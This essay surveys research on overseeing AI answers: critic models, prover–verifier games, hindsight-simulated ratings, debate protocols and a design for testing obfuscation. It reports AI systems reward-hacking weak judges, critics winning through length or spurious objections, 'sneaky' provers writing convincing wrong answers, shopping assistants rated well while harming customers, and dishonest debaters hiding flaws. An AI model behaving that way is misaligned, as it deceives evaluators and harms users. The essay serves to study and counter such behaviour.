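A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. For an early critic at OpenAI, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of it. The critic attached each comment to a quotation from the answer, so readers knew where to look. The contractors also recorded whether each critique contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, because a critique that finds a serious bug may also make a false claim.

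Critics have since become part of training. One large project in mathematical reasoning used one model to criticise proofs and another to criticise the criticisms. Recent evidence suggests that critics help in some cases. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), strong models solved programming and logic problems and weaker models judged the solutions. In three of five pairings, adding a critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

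The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. Once those judges had the critic's objections, they did much less checking themselves and summarised the objections instead of verifying them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

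*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested critics during training. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model that never saw the correct answers judged the solutions. If the judge gave the solver a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the solver had learned what the judge would wrongly accept. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%.

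In early runs without a word limit, the critics' critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long text. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of exploitation is probably the default unless developers restrict the players. They therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain itself. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic also learned to win with spurious objections. Evidently, rewarding a critic for persuading a judge can teach it to obfuscate, just as it can with an assistant.

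The main objection to critics is that they may miss the same errors as the evaluator or the assistant. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the same model was both the solver and the critic. A model that wrongly assumes in its answer that the borrower's debt stays at $10,000 may well make the same mistake when it looks for faults. Training would then favour the errors that both the critic and the judge miss, much as filtering out harmful conversations led to subtler manipulation in the booking experiment.

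### Training against a weaker reader

A developer could instead subtract points for text that is hard to read. The penalty would have to be large, since an assistant that obscures only its wrong answers gains from doing so until evaluators reject half of all dense answers. A standard readability formula would be a poor measure for this penalty because it counts features such as sentence length, so the one-sentence loan answer would score very well despite being wrong.

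Prover–verifier training replaces the formula with a reader that has to judge whether the answer is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used it on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover was a large model from the GPT-4 family that wrote solutions, and the verifier was a much smaller one, built with about a thousandth of the computing power. The method works in rounds:

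1. The verifier trains on a mixture of right and wrong solutions and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that do.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training material, so a trick that fooled it in one round is less likely to work in the next.

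To calculate the reward, the method subtracts the average score of a batch of solutions from the score of each one. A solution that scores no better than average receives −1. A helpful prover's solution that scores above average earns the difference if it is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. Suppose the helpful prover writes four answers to the loan question:

| Answer | Verifier's score | Score minus the average | Reward |
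|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right but dense | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong and clear | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Wrong but dense | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Only the clear, right answer earns a positive reward. Counterintuitively, the dense wrong answer loses less than the dense right one. Kirchner and colleagues found that this rule, which puts being convincing first, worked better in practice than one that put correctness first.

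OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a comparison with a prover trained only to get the right answer. That prover became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they had before the training. The reward ignored how the solutions read and did not favor hiding anything, so unreadable answers are not in themselves a sign of approval training.

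Prover–verifier training kept the solutions readable. By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and they had become faster over the rounds. But the method improved accuracy only about half as much as training on correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, and when the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Including known answers in the reward may also matter. When the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, as in ordinary approval training, people became no better at judging its solutions. This result and the finding that people increasingly missed the sneaky prover's errors both come from a pilot study with ten evaluators, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned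 or tired along the way.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. Together they got 56.9% of test problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained by a method similar to the older one. That prover's score may be low partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily.

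An assistant can game a trained verifier, just as it can game a readability formula. In the first round of Kirchner and colleagues' training, a very small model could distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly by their style. A verifier that learned to recognise the style could score well without checking any arithmetic, but it would then accept wrong answers written in the helpful style. The two styles became harder to distinguish in later rounds. That is reassuring for school mathematics, but the method needs known answers, and developers depend on approval for questions that don't have them.

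### Rating the answer after the result

The borrower might approve of the page-long answer today and regret it three years later. Developers cannot wait three years for a rating, but they can simulate the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants this way. A simulated customer asked about products, decided what to buy and then learned whether the purchase had the feature she needed. A simulated evaluator compared the conversations only after she had learned this. A second set of assistants learned from ratings given before the outcome.

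The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Ratings ran from 1 to 5. The benefit score was −1 if the product they bought lacked the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum score was 1.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
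| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the assistants apart until they saw what they had bought. A developer using immediate ratings would have slightly preferred the assistant that left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

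Delayed ratings should also reduce the reward for obfuscation, since hiding an error doesn't change its consequences. If outcomes exposed every error in the approval model with half the answers wrong, plain answers would get 50% approval and dense ones 45%. Liang and colleagues did not test this effect directly. Their example of a misleading answer is an outright false claim by the assistant that a television has 8K resolution.

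The simulation may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect one can still help as long as it never sees the assistant's answer. A simulator that works only from the two banks' figures will predict the same savings whether the advice ran to one sentence or a page, so the assistant can't improve the prediction by writing differently. If the simulator also doesn't account for the debt shrinking each month, it will predict a saving of $100 and training will reward the wrong advice, though it still won't favour the dense version over the clear one.

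The shopping tasks also suited the method because a table listed each product's real features and each choice had an immediate consequence. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect are harder to simulate. People who bought nothing also learned nothing more about the products. Likewise, if an assistant wrongly told the borrower to stay with her bank, she could mark the advice down only after seeing what the other loan would have cost.

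### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

Debate extends the idea of a critic. Two models argue about an answer and repeatedly narrow the dispute until a human judge can settle what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value, the defender traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

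The method depends on the honest side finding the flaw. It would probably work for the page-long loan answer, because a competent opponent could point to the table row that ignores the monthly repayments. However, *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

They illustrate the problem with a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it is the product of smaller numbers, but the test doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater insists that it is prime, claiming that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above *X* except itself. At least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, which is far too hard for a number this size. If the dishonest debater divides the claims into smaller and smaller ranges,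 almost every range the judge examines really will contain no factor.

The judge sees one side defend a long argument and the other insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge can see exactly the same thing when the argument is correct and a dishonest opponent attacks it. Checking a few steps at random won't help much, because ten checks have only a 1% chance of finding a single flaw among 1,000 steps.

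Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, since the difficulty of factoring is well known. They were more worried that, in their experiments with human debaters, they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. After ten such claims, the chance that all are true is only about one in 1,000 if they are independent, but even the debater doesn't know which are false.

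### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover–estimator debate no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim, and a person judges the last claim.

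Suppose the prover says that the long number is prime and divides the possible values of its smallest factor into 100 ranges. One range contains the factor, but nobody knows which. The estimator says that exactly one of the 100 claims is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 99% is too low, its expected reward is

0.99 × (1 − 0.99) + 0.01 × (0 − 0.99) = 0.

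The prover also earns zero on average by saying that 99% is too high. It can score above zero on average only if it knows something about the flaw's location that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can prevent this on average, using computation comparable to the prover's. An earlier version of their main theorem had an error, which they corrected by redefining one of its assumptions.

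That assumption, called stability, is that small errors in the supporting claims cannot easily overturn the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn it. If only 50 do, one error is enough. An honest prover can win when 66 studies support the conclusion but may lose when only 50 do, because an estimator can then cast doubt on the conclusion by doubting each study only slightly.

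The guarantee also requires that the honest prover can answer every smaller question that comes up, and that the person who judges the final claim is right. It holds on average across questions, so the protocol may still favour the wrong side on a particular one.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this last limitation for the same kinds of problem. In its version, the opponent can either choose a supporting claim to examine or object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses. Suppose the prover says that 66 of the 99 studies support the conclusion when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must then be misrepresented, so each random check has about a one in four chance of finding one, and ten checks would find at least one about 94% of the time. If the prover lists only 50 studies and misrepresents one, ten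 random checks of different studies would find it 20% of the time.

Both protocols therefore reject some true answers because their supporting arguments are fragile. This could be a serious problem in mathematics, where one bad step can invalidate a proof, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such claims to automatic proof checkers. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement only as a source of yes-or-no answers. An assistant trained under these rules would have a reason to prefer robust arguments to fragile ones. But both results are mathematical and don't show that language models would learn to behave this way.

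### Measuring the effect of training

Developers could test any of these methods by measuring how well people check answers from before and after training. Kirchner and colleagues' main human experiment is a good starting point. It collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, each of whom saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model. The researchers left out problems for which they had only right or only wrong solutions, and limited each person to four hours of work. A test for obfuscation could adapt the design as follows:

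1. **Fix the questions first.** Choose questions with known answers, keep them out of training, and collect many answers to each from both versions of the assistant.
2. **Match the difficulty.** Keep the questions for which both versions produced at least one right and one wrong answer. Report each version's overall accuracy separately, because this selection hides any improvement.
3. **Hide the source.** Assign answers to evaluators at random and in mixed order, without telling them which version wrote each one. Nobody should see the same question twice.
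4. **Use two time limits.** Give some evaluators a realistic limit, and let others take as long as they like, so that checking times have room to rise.
5. **Separate right answers from wrong ones.** For each version, report the false positive rate, the share of right answers that people rejected, and the checking time for right and wrong answers.

An evaluation would need about 390 judgements of wrong answers from each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 50%. The number would be higher in practice, because judgements by the same person or of the same answer are not independent.

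The combination of results matters more than any one of them:

| Change after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People accept more wrong answers, and only wrong answers take longer to check | The assistant writes less clearly when it is wrong |
| People accept more wrong answers, and all answers take longer to check | A general change of style also hides errors |
| People accept more wrong answers, but checking takes no longer | The errors have become more persuasive |
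| All answers take longer to check, but people accept no more wrong ones | The answers are harder to check, but people make up for it with time |

Two further comparisons would help identify the cause. The first is with a version of the assistant trained for just as long on correctness alone, since that training also made solutions harder to read in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. The second is with a plain rewrite of each answer that keeps every claim and mistake. If people find the loan error in the rewrite but miss it in the original, the difference must come from how the original was written.
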